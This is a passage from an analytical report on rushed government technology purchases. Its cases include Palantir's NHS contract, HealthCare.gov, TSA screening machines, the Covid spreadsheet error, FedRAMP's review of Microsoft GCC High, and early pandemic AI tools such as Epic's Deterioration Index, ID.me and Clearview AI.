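The contract may already cover this. Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, says that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support if the contract ends, and concludes that ministers could have let the contract lapse in 2027 without a gap in service. He answers the objection about the four months, but not Thompson's point about lost improvements.

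Palantir welcomed the extension as "good news for patients and for the NHS". Foxglove calls it the lock-in it had warned about for years (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). Hegarty also quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would use the time to "better position itself for future contracts".

### Lock-in or a satisfied customer?

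A buyer is locked in when it stays with a supplier it would leave if switching took no money or effort. A renewal alone doesn't prove this, because satisfied customers renew too.

Comparing agencies that accepted Microsoft's free year of the G5 with similar agencies that declined it would help explain why agencies later paid for it. Microsoft says the SolarWinds attack persuaded agencies that they needed better security. If so, agencies that declined the free year should also have started buying the G5, since they experienced the same attack. If most did not, the free year must have made the difference, either by locking agencies in or by showing them that the product was good. ProPublica did not report such a comparison. Agencies' earlier refusal to pay for the G5 fits the lock-in explanation, but they may also have underestimated the threat before 2020.

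Independent evidence that the product works would help separate these explanations. *NHS* (Ahmed, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in April 2026, stated that the Federated Data Platform was well ahead of its benefits forecast and had exceeded every target. By the end of March, 117 of England's 134 acute hospital trusts were using it, against a contractual target of 100. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because NHS England's planning guidance had told trusts they "should" sign up. Officials say they later made clear that trusts with better tools could keep them.

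Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the June hearing that nobody yet knew what would have happened without the platform. Some hospitals may have shortened their waiting lists just by removing patients who had died or no longer needed treatment. Hennessy said other software could do this too. NHS England has since acknowledged that it lacks evidence for the claimed benefits, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform, but its final report is not due until 2029, long after ministers had to decide on the extension.

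The reasons a buyer gives when it renews are more direct evidence. A satisfied buyer can show that it compared the product with alternatives and preferred it, while a locked-in buyer cites the time and disruption of switching, as the British review reportedly did. Ministers extended the contract while warning of "over-dependence" and announcing a search for its successor, which suggests they were at least partly locked in.

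The NHS may still have been satisfied with the software. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said its objections had nothing to do with the quality of Palantir's products, according to The Register's *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract*. Dependence may not have raised the price the NHS pays, either. The two extra years were an option in a contract that Palantir won against competitors, so Palantir probably set the price for those years before the NHS came to rely on the platform.

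Much of the time pressure was avoidable. NHS England knew from 2023 that the contract's first term would end in March 2027, and its previous competition had taken more than 15 months. If it had started another in 2025, ministers would have had a real alternative.

### When the buyer caused the dependence

An authority that cannot leave its supplier may want to award it the next contract directly, arguing that nobody else can do the work. The EU's Court of Justice restricted this in *Česká republika* (C-578/23, 2025).

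The Czech finance ministry bought a tax information system from IBM in 1992, and IBM kept the copyright in the source code. In 2016, partly because of that copyright, the tax administration gave IBM's Czech subsidiary, without competition, a maintenance contract worth about €1.3 million. The Czech competition authority found this unlawful. It argued that the tax administration's predecessor had itself created the dependence on IBM. The administration replied that only IBM could have supplied the system in 1992, that IBM had refused to transfer the copyright and that a new system would be too expensive.

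The Court ruled that before making such an award, an authority must prove that technical reasons or exclusive rights make it absolutely necessary to use one supplier, and that it is not responsible for that situation. An authority is responsible if it could have got what it needed without creating the dependence, or if it later had a realistic and affordable way to end it. This applies even if it did not intend to restrict competition.

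Judges must therefore look at both the original contract and what the authority did or failed to do afterwards. The 1992 contract alone could not count against the Czech tax administration, because EU procurement law did not apply at the time. But the country joined the EU in May 2004, nearly 12 years before the disputed procedure began. The Court left the Czech judges to decide whether the administration could reasonably have ended its dependence on the supplier in that time. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must also consider whether its attempts to do so were sufficient.

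The same reasoning should apply to software that an EU authority buys in an emergency, although the Czech contract was not urgent. In the first weeks of a crisis, the authority may have no alternative to a proprietary system. If it wants to make another direct award five years later, it will have to explain what it did in the meantime to become less dependent. Some doubt remains because the Court was interpreting a 2004 directive that the EU has since replaced.

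The ruling also does not bind British courts, and it covers only new contracts awarded without competition. An authority that uses an extension option in a contract it put out to tender, as the NHS did, is not making a new direct award. A supplier that wins one contract with several such options can therefore keep a dependent customer for years before this test applies.

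## Why do rushed systems fail on security and basic function?

Dependence on a supplier does the most harm when the product is insecure or doesn't work. Governments test and review products to catch such problems early, but haste can undermine those checks. Officials facing a fixed deadline may run out of time for testing. They may install equipment before trying it where staff will use it, or let a makeshift tool carry data that they must not lose. Security reviewers may also lack the staff or the backing to reject a product that agencies already use.

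### HealthCare.gov and the fixed date

The Affordable Care Act, which became law in March 2010, required a health insurance marketplace in every American state by January 2014. The federal government had to run one for any state that didn't build its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for this work. HHS set the opening for 1 October 2013 so that people could pick a plan before coverage began. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported, in a case study that draws on interviews with 86 people, that some CMS staff and contractors wrongly believed the law set the October date.

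In September 2011, to start quickly, CMS hired CGI Federal to build the main system before deciding what the system had to do. GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), an audit of the contracts, found that CMS did not yet know how many states would take part or how many people might enrol. Because of this uncertainty, CMS agreed to pay CGI Federal's allowable costs whether or not the company finished the work. GAO thought this arrangement might have been reasonable, but it required closer supervision than CMS provided.

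A second company, QSSI, built a data hub to check applicants' details against other government records. The table shows how much CMS committed to each company's contract and to the contract that later replaced CGI Federal's.

| Contract | Initial commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Main system (CGI Federal) | $56 million, September 2011 | over $209 million, February 2014 |
| Data hub (QSSI) | $30 million, September 2011 | nearly $85 million, February 2014 |
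| Main system, replacement contract (Accenture) | $91 million, January 2014 | over $175 million, June 2014 |

Changing requirements caused much of the growth. CMS was still making policy decisions in 2013, and some of them forced CGI Federal to redo finished work. In about 40 cases, CMS staff who had no authority to change the contracts told contractors to do extra work, which cost more than $30 million in total. CMS later decided the work was necessary and added money to pay for it. CGI Federal attributed about $60 million of the growth to software and hardware that CMS had expected another contractor to supply.

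Late changes also left less time for testing. As one contractor told the inspector general's staff, "You can't test what is not built." CMS had planned to review the main system's readiness in March 2013, but moved the review to September and then completed only part of it. It never ran a full end-to-end test, in which testers go through the whole process as a customer would, because the parts arrived too late. Some of the tests it did run were hard to interpret, since the test documents lacked criteria for a pass, as GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) reports.

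CMS had plenty of warning. In May 2013 it asked CGI Federal for a fairly simple module that would let people create accounts from 1 July. A week after that date, CMS staff found 105 defects in it. Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS leaders and project managers received 18 detailed written warnings about the project, but few people saw them all. Findings from the consulting firm McKinsey went only to senior officials, and a technical reviewer's reports went only to technical staff.

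Even so, CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some officials feared that missing the date would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CMS had survived a delay before, when the website for Medicare's drug benefit missed three promised dates and opened three weeks late.

On 26 September, five days before the launch, CMS found that HealthCare.gov could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. A contractor more than doubled the computing capacity in about three days, renting planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. But the added capacity could not make up for bad code, which in some cases queried the database over 100 times for an operation that should have taken one or two queries. Every visitor also had to pass through an account system that QSSI had built for lighter traffic, because it expected people to be able to browse plans without an account.

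On 1 October, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, about five times as many as CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours. Six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

### An authorisation before the tests were finished

The same shortage of time affected security. In a separate audit, also called *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), GAO found that CMS's security contractor had been unable to test all the controls on one complete version of the main system. Under CMS's guide, officials should refuse a security authorisation if high-risk problems found in testing remained open. On 24 September 2013, the agency's chief information security officer warned that the system did not reasonably meet CMS's security requirements.

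Three days later, the head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorisation, on condition that staff finish the security tests and monitor the system continuously. The agency's chief information officer would normally have signed it, but senior officials decided that someone of higher rank should accept the risk. CMS also let four states that had not yet met all of its security requirements connect to the data hub for 60 days. It said that no data was compromised as a result, and all four states later qualified for full authorisation.

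The interim authorisation usefully included an expiry date and made a senior official answerable for the risk. CMS carried out more tests, and in March 2014 it gave the main system a full one-year authorisation. But those tests didn't cover the operating systems and network equipment, which CMS either excluded or assumed to be secure. GAO found that testing was still incomplete in June 2014. It also found weak password controls, missing software patches and no working backup site. The health department disputed some of GAO's facts but accepted its recommendations on these weaknesses in full or in part.

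The inspector general put most of the blame on a lack of clear leadership, although the case study also lists the fixed deadline among the project's risks. The data hub partly supports the inspector general's view. CMS ordered it at the same time, for the same launch and on the same type of contract, but had already built a prototype and could tell QSSI more clearly what it wanted. The hub received a full three-year security authorisation in early September 2013. But it was also technically simpler, so clearer requirements may not explain all of the difference.

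Within two months, CMS had repaired HealthCare.gov enough to serve large numbers of users, and 5.4 million people had selected a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. Staff from CMS and its contractors began working as one team and concentrated on the most important functions. For the second enrolment period, CMS tested extensively and held back features that weren't ready.

CGI Federal, which had built the faulty system, lost little. CMS refused to pay it about $267,000 in fees, roughly 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees it did pay. CMS hired Accenture as the replacement under a letter contract, which let work start in January 2014, three months before CMS and Accenture agreed on final terms.

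### Airport machines without a field trial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport screening in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first new checkpoint technology it began to roll out was the explosives trace portal, a booth that blows air at a passenger and analyses the loosened particles for explosives.

TSA already had reason to doubt the portals. Tests of earlier models in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that they did not work reliably in airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009). The agency then chose different models and sent 101 of them to airports in 2006 without first trying those models under working conditions, although its own purchasing guidance recommended such a trial. Officials told GAO they went ahead to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers.

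A laboratory test can show that a machine detects explosives under controlled conditions, but not how it will cope with dirt, crowds and constant use, or how often it will need repair. TSA skipped the field trial that could have tested this. The portals broke down frequently and cost more to maintain than the agency had expected. In June 2006, five months into the rollout, TSA halted it because of the machines' poor performance and high installation costs. It kept using the portals it had already installed, although it could not say whether they were more effective than its existing screening methods.

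The terrorist threat was serious, but more than four years had passed since the 2001 attacks. TSA could have tried the new portal models at a few airports first. That would have put some portals into service quickly, and the agency would probably have learned about the breakdowns before installing 101 machines.

After a passenger tried to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253 on 25 December 2009, TSA raised the number of body scanners it planned to install from 878 to 1,800 and decided to use them as a primary screening method where feasible, GAO reported. The agency said that this time it had completed trials under working conditions before the main rollout. Officials said the scanners had performed as well as physical pat-downs in those trials, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony on the scanners.

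Two months before the December 2009 attack, GAO reported that TSA had not assessed how a terrorist might evade the scanners. In January 2010, GAO told Congress that it was therefore unclear whether the scanners would have detected the bomber's device. TSA more than doubled its planned number of scanners before it had settled that question. A trial with ordinary passengers shows whether equipment works from day to day, but the buyer of a security product also needs someone to try to defeat it.

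### The lost Covid-19 test results

In a crisis, staff often use tools they already have. A spreadsheet costs nothing extra, needs no new contract and works well for small amounts of data. But an Excel worksheet holds only 65,536 rows in the older file format and just over a million in the newer one, so this stopgap can fail within months if the data keeps growing.

In England in 2020, contact tracers used positive test results to find people who might have caught Covid-19, so that those people could isolate before infecting others. Between 25 September and 2 October, a spreadsheet of case information reached its row limit, and the cases beyond the limit did not reach the tracers on time. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a working paper by the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber, reports 15,841 delayed cases, around 15 to 20 percent of all cases in England at the time. The error came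 to light on 3 October.

HealthCare.gov's failure was obvious within hours, but this one lasted eight days. A shortened list of cases can look complete, so its users may have no reason to suspect a fault. Staff could have caught the error on the first day by comparing the number of cases sent with the number received. The UK's governments spent so much on the testing programme that lack of money doesn't explain the missing check.

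The spreadsheet error gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of contact tracing, which is ordinarily hard to separate from everything else that changes during an epidemic. No health service would agree to withhold tracing from randomly chosen areas in a pandemic as an experiment. The error did something similar by accident, because some areas lost a much larger share of their cases than others.

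Suppose two towns had the same infection rate in mid-September, rising at the same speed, and the error then delayed tracing for 30 percent of cases in one town and 5 percent in the other. If infections afterwards rose faster in the first town, and the towns were otherwise alike, the extra delays would be the likely cause. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021) used this kind of comparison across England and described its evidence as close to the ideal of a randomised trial.

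Graeber and his co-author estimated that contact tracing had a large effect. Graeber said in the research's *Non-Technical Summary* that the size of the effect suggested a well-functioning tracing system might matter even more than they had previously thought. If so, the lost rows probably led to many infections that prompt tracing would have prevented.

The size of that harm is much less certain than the number of delayed cases. The method assumes that the error struck areas more or less at random. If the worst-affected areas were already heading for larger outbreaks, the estimate would include infections that would have happened anyway. It could instead be too low, because infected people travel and some of the harm may have appeared in the comparison areas. The estimate also comes from a single week in one country, and tracing may matter more or less at other stages of an epidemic.

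### FedRAMP and GCC High

FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security programme, spent most of five years reviewing Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High). The pressure to approve the product came mainly from agencies that had started using it during the review.

GCC High is a set of cloud services, including email, that agencies use for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. FedRAMP's small team had never kept up with applications, so many agencies reviewed products against its standards themselves and began using them while FedRAMP's review continued. The Justice Department approved GCC High this way in early 2020 and soon installed it across the department. FedRAMP received the application that April, according to ProPublica, which obtained internal records and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

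FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and how the company encrypted it in transit. If a system decrypts data at some point along the route, an intruder there may be able to read it. Microsoft said that producing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted data. The reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

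By October 2023, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Brian Conrad, the interim director, ended the review and told the company it would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

By then, rejecting GCC High had become difficult because other agencies and defence contractors had also adopted it, and the Justice Department could not easily stop using it. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. Rogers had approved the product for the department in 2020. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the review.

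A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the product's many services and found basic problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, it reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High, and concluded that authorising the product with conditions was better value. FedRAMP authorised it on 26 December 2024 and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

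Switching costs constrained the regulator too. Each agency that adopted GCC High during the review made it harder for FedRAMP to reject the product. Microsoft complained that the delay was holding back sales, but it could still sell the product during the review, so it had less reason to produce the diagrams.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of its authorisation. It also says FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 team's findings. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, admitted that the diagrams always lacked something but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for drawing them. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, did not answer written questions about GCC High.

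### Who pays the assessors

FedRAMP also relies on outside firms to assess each product, and the cloud company chooses and pays them. An assessor that reports serious problems therefore risks losing a client. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to confidentially share any concerns they were unwilling to put in their official reports.

A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, said it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. ProPublica reports that both still recommended the product. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

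The GSA says the payment arrangement "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should record any problems formally so the supplier can fix them. Formal findings would also help other buyers. A private warning might make FedRAMP's reviewers more careful, but an agency that read only the official assessment wouldn't see it.

The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency has since cut FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million a year, the lowest in a decade. The programme has meanwhile approved record numbers of products, and people who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. The cuts came after the GCC High decision, so they can't explain it, but they leave fewer people to check that Microsoft keeps to the conditions.

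The GSA says FedRAMP now has stronger oversight, and that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risks themselves, rather than to decide whether a service is secure enough. A 2024 White House memo described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP would test cloud companies' security claims. The GSA's version leaves the final judgement to agencies, many of which lack the staff for a thorough review.

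ProPublica's evidence shows that the reviewers could not establish whether GCC High was secure. It does not show that the product was insecure, and ProPublica did not report a breach. In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work. Microsoft's security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. The company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

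## What happened when AI tools were adopted in earlier emergencies?

Anyone who tried to log in to HealthCare.gov could see that it had failed. An AI tool can run smoothly and still give wrong answers, because it produces estimates, such as a patient's risk of dying or the likely name of a person in a photograph. Someone has to check those estimates against the facts. Between 2020 and 2022, hospitals and governments adopted several such tools after sudden shocks. Each tool did one job and was much narrower and weaker than the frontier AI of 2026, but they are the closest precedents for adopting AI in a crisis.

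### Hundreds of models for Covid-19

In early 2020, hospitals needed to know which patients had Covid-19 and which of those would become dangerously ill. Researchers built prediction models to estimate these risks from data like age, blood results or chest X-rays.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), published in the medical journal BMJ, and updated the review four times, finishing in July 2022. They screened almost 127,000 titles published up to February 2021 and found 412 studies, containing 731 new models or tests of existing ones. Reviewers then used a standard checklist to rate each entry's "risk of bias". Bias here means that a study's design probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, not that the model treats some group unfairly.

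The last update covers the 606 entries that predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare. The reviewers had stopped following diagnostic models because laboratory tests had become easy to get.

| Risk of bias | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear | 32 | 5% |
| Low | 29 | 5% |

Of the 606 entries, 381 were new models, and only seven of those had a low risk of bias. The most common fault was too little data. Researchers typically built a model from about 400 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome they wanted to predict. With so few cases, a model easily picks up coincidences that won't recur elsewhere. But a quarter of the entries were flawed only in their statistical analysis, so a shortage of good patient data doesn't explain all the failures.

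Some models built quickly were still good. Four of the seven sound models belonged to QCovid, a set that estimated the British public's risk of hospital admission and death. Models for the general population typically drew on data from more than 1.6 million people.

A high risk of bias doesn't prove that a model was useless. Most of these models were research papers, not products that a government had bought, so the review is better evidence of what a hurried buyer had to choose from. About 40 percent of the new models came in a form that doctors could use at once, such as a web calculator. Wynants and colleagues advised against using most of them routinely until someone had tested them on other patients.

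### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020. After they excluded irrelevant papers and those with too little detail to reproduce, 61 remained (62 in the version published in 2021). None described a model ready for clinical use.

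Some of the samples were unsuitable. In 16 of the 61 papers, researchers compared X-rays of adults who had Covid-19 with pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. A model could do well on that comparison by telling adults from small children.

Other papers tested models on images from the models' training data. Researchers merged public collections and released them under new names, often without noticing that the collections overlapped. One team reported a test on outside data, but that data included both of the collections the team had used for training.

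A subtler fault arises when the sick and the healthy come mostly from different hospitals. Suppose researchers train a model on 2,000 X-rays. Hospital A supplies 900 images of people with Covid and 100 of people without it, while Hospital B supplies 100 of people with it and 900 of people without it. The two hospitals' machines leave slightly different traces on the images. A model could use those traces to label every image from A as Covid and every image from B as clear, without using any information about the lungs. It would be right 1,800 times out of 2,000, or 90 percent. If the researchers tested it on more images from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, it would again score about 90 percent.

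Suppose a third hospital, with a machine like A's, tries the model on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have Covid-19. The model labels all 1,000 as infected and is right about 200.

Real models did find such traces. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that a model could distinguish between hospitals using a patch of an X-ray only eight pixels square. Another team, which Roberts and colleagues cite, removed the lungs from the images and could still identify almost perfectly which collection each image came from.

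The effect on accuracy could be large. Two published models, COVID-Net and CoroNet, each had a reported accuracy of about 93 percent on their own data, but *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) reports that accuracy dropped dramatically on outside images. CoroNet missed most of the confirmed Covid cases in one of the new sets. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that taking both sick and healthy patients from one hospital system didn't reliably solve the problem. In its tests on American images the models had not seen, accuracy was 88 percent after training with Spanish Covid images but 68 percent after training with German ones.

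A buyer could have caught these faults by testing the tools on its own patients. 47 of the 61 papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data, so their published accuracy figures couldn't replace that test.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

When Covid-19 began, many American hospitals already had a prediction tool in their software. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, had released its Deterioration Index in 2017 and had not designed it for Covid-19. Every 15 minutes, the index turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will soon need intensive care or die.

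By late April 2020, dozens of hospitals were using the index on Covid patients, though many were still struggling to work out whether it was effective for those patients, according to a STAT report summarised in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Hospitals would normally have tried it on hundreds of patients first. In Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), a doctor at a hospital group in Washington state said the tool was "helping save lives".

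In March 2020, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It was preparing a field hospital for stable patients and needed a way to choose them. *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter) reported that the health system adopted the index two weeks before the field hospital's planned opening, although no peer-reviewed research showed how well the index worked.

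Michigan's researchers began testing the index straight away. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covers 392 Covid admissions between March and May 2020. Patients whose score reached 68.8 had a 74 percent chance of needing intensive care or dying, so a high score was a useful warning. But only 39 percent of the patients who deteriorated ever scored that high. About one in ten patients who stayed below the lower cut-off also deteriorated, too many for low scores to be a safe basis for sending patients to the field hospital. "Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee responsible for such tools, told Reuter. The expected surge did not come, so Michigan never had to choose patients this way.

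The University of Minnesota's health system was more cautious. It switched the index on in 2020 but hid the scores from doctors and nurses, so researchers could compare the predictions with what happened to patients without the scores affecting care. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 13,737 patients at eight hospitals in early 2021. With the threshold low enough to give a timely warning of half the deteriorations, staff would have had to check about 48 high scores for each correct warning. The index caught only 8 percent of deteriorations when the threshold was high enough for one warning in ten to be correct.

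Researchers often summarise the performance of such tools with the AUROC, the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who will deteriorate than to one who won't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The index scored 0.79 in Michigan. In Minnesota it scored 0.69 when the researchers took each patient's highest score, and 0.76 when they counted every prediction separately. Epic first reported 0.80 by the per-patient method, then switched in late 2022 to counting every prediction and now reports 0.71.

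*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of the index, not including Minnesota's, and found an average of 0.79, so Epic's original claim held up fairly well overall. But results varied between groups of patients, from 0.63 in a Covid group to 0.85. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did much worse than advertised, averaging 0.65 against the company's range of 0.76 to 0.83. A hospital that trusted both tools because Epic supplied them would have been wrong about the sepsis tool.

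These studies measure how well the index ranks patients, not whether it saved lives. To find that out, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients treated with and without it.

Of the 26 hospitals that answered Reuter's survey in early 2021, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response. Duke Health was among the hospitals that chose to wait. Erich Huang, its chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to one month's conditions would still suit the next. Most of the hospitals surveyed did not tell patients when they used a model in their care.

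### Face matching for unemployment benefits

More than 22 million Americans lost their jobs in the pandemic, and criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits. States had to pay genuine claimants quickly and reject impostors. At least 25 state agencies hired ID.me, a company that checks identities online by comparing a selfie with the photo on an ID document. They paid it nearly $45 million, according to an investigation by two congressional committees (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait*, 2022).

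ID.me told the committees that its automated check could not verify 10 to 15 percent of users. Those people had to show their documents to an employee on a video call. The figure is not an error rate, because some of them were presumably impostors whom the software rightly stopped. But the honest ones could not get paid until someone took their call.

A small failure rate can create a lot of work. In a state with 100,000 new claimants, 10,000 to 15,000 would need a video call, which at ten minutes each would take ID.me roughly 1,700 to 2,500 hours of staff time. In April 2021 the average wait for a call exceeded four hours in 14 of the 21 states where the company checked unemployment claims, and it was nearly ten hours in North Dakota. ID.me had also stopped letting people book appointments because it thought they were "hindering efficiency".

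Long waits were hardest on people without their own equipment. About 15 percent of American adults had no smartphone and 23 percent had no computer, and someone using a shared computer in a public library can't easily wait five hours for a call. In New Jersey, the average wait was six minutes. The state had hired another company to check identities in person, and the committees attributed the shorter wait to this, although one state is weak evidence.

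The committees also accused ID.me of misleading potential customers. At an April 2021 meeting, the company told the IRS that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". That may have been true that day, but it was well below the month's average in most of the states ID.me served. The IRS later used ID.me for a child tax credit. After a public outcry over privacy and security, it announced that it would stop.

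In June 2021 ID.me's chief executive claimed that the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims. The Labor Department's inspector general later identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud. An analysis of claims data can miss fraud, so the true total may have been higher, but ID.me could not show the committees how it had reached its figure. One source it cited, a Heritage Foundation estimate of $357 billion, had relied on ID.me's earlier claim.

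ID.me rejected the accusation. Its chief executive said he "would never use a claim about a national crisis" to benefit the company, the Journal of Accountancy reported. A spokesman told CyberScoop that criticism of the fraud estimate was "premature". The spokesman also said the company regretted the long waits and had since hired more staff.

The committees' findings do not include how much fraud the face checks prevented or how many honest claimants gave up. Without both numbers, nobody can say whether the checks were worth the delay. The fraud was real, and a state with no identity checks would have paid more impostors.

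### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. A user uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training. Ukraine's defence ministry began using the tool on 12 March, according to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI’s facial recognition during war* (2022). Clearview then had over 10 billion photographs, including more than 2 billion from VKontakte, a Russian social network.

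The company had its own reasons to help. It was fighting privacy lawsuits in the United States, and several countries had found its methods illegal. Helping Ukraine gave it a chance to show its technology being used for a more sympathetic purpose.

Officials first used the tool to identify dead Russian soldiers and find their relatives through social media, as Ukraine's vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in The Japan Times (2022). Early in the war, five agencies had 200 accounts and had run about 5,000 searches, according to *Seeing Through the Fog of War*. Bergengruen reported in *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by November 2023, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies had access and had run at least 350,000 searches.

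By then they were also using it to screen people at checkpoints, help citizens who had lost their papers, and investigate collaborators. Prosecutors for Crimea said it helped them identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia and 198 Ukrainian children taken to Russia or occupied territory. The State Bureau of Investigation had used it on drug dealers, in cases unrelated to the war.

The largest claimed benefit was identifying more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Bergengruen's article relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and Clearview, and gives no count of wrong matches. Clearview says its software is 99.85 percent accurate, but a laboratory figure is a poor guide to accuracy on grainy photographs or burned faces. The software may also return a similar-looking stranger if the person pictured isn't in the database.

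Users can sometimes check a match. In a BBC report, Clayton described a dead man whose tattoo matched one in an online photograph. But guards at a checkpoint may have only minutes and no second source. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs an American privacy group, warned Reuters that a mistake there could lead to civilian deaths. Ton-That said that nobody should rely on the tool alone to identify someone, and that users had to enter a case number and a reason for each search.

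Clearview could not fully control what people did with the results. The Record asked Ton-That about the IT Army, a volunteer hacking group, using the technology to contact dead soldiers' families as propaganda. He said officials had assured him this was not their procedure, but added that in wartime "Those things can happen."

### How the three cases compare

In each case, most of the figures available at the start came from the seller. Hospitals had Epic's own tests, the IRS had ID.me's account of its waiting times, and Ukraine had Clearview's accuracy claim. Michigan, unusually, began its own test as soon as it adopted the tool.

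Testing was also much easier in hospitals. Staff record whether a patient goes to intensive care or dies, so researchers can compare each prediction with the outcome within weeks. Benefit agencies can't tell as easily whether a tool was right, because a claimant who gives up on a video call might be an impostor or might have run out of time at the library. In a war, a wrongful stop at a checkpoint may never be recorded as a mistake.

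The tools also had different amounts of power over people. Doctors could overrule the Epic index by examining the patient. Claimants had to get through ID.me to receive their money, so a shortage of people to answer calls could harm them even when the face matching worked properly. A Clearview match was supposed to be only a lead, but the official using it decided how much to rely on it.

The tools also fared differently after the first rush. Michigan was already looking at alternatives to the Epic index in early 2021, partly because Epic kept the details of the model secret. The IRS backed away from ID.me after the public objected. Ukraine was planning to expand its use of Clearview, which was still free 20 months into the war. Fedorov suggested customs and banking as the next areas. Tetiana Avdieieva, a human-rights lawyer in Kyiv, told Bergengruen that this spread into peacetime systems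 worried her.

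## Is haste itself to blame?

Almost all the accounts of failure so far come from audits, inquiries and investigative journalism, which rarely examine emergency purchases that arrived on time and worked. Canada's Parliament asked for the ArriveCAN audit, for example, and GAO's reports on HealthCare.gov came after its launch had failed in public. Government technology projects also fail often when nobody is in a hurry, so some of the rushed ones would probably have failed even with more time.

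### How audits can exaggerate the effect of haste

Suppose a government runs 200 technology projects, half of them in a hurry (all numbers here are invented). Forty of the hurried projects and thirty of the others fail. Auditors examine half of the hurried failures, because emergencies attract attention, but only one in six of the ordinary failures. They also examine one in ten successes of each kind.

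| | Hurried projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Failed | 40 | 30 |
| Failures that auditors examine | 20 | 5 |
| Successes that auditors examine | 6 | 7 |
| Failure rate among audited projects | 77% | 42% |

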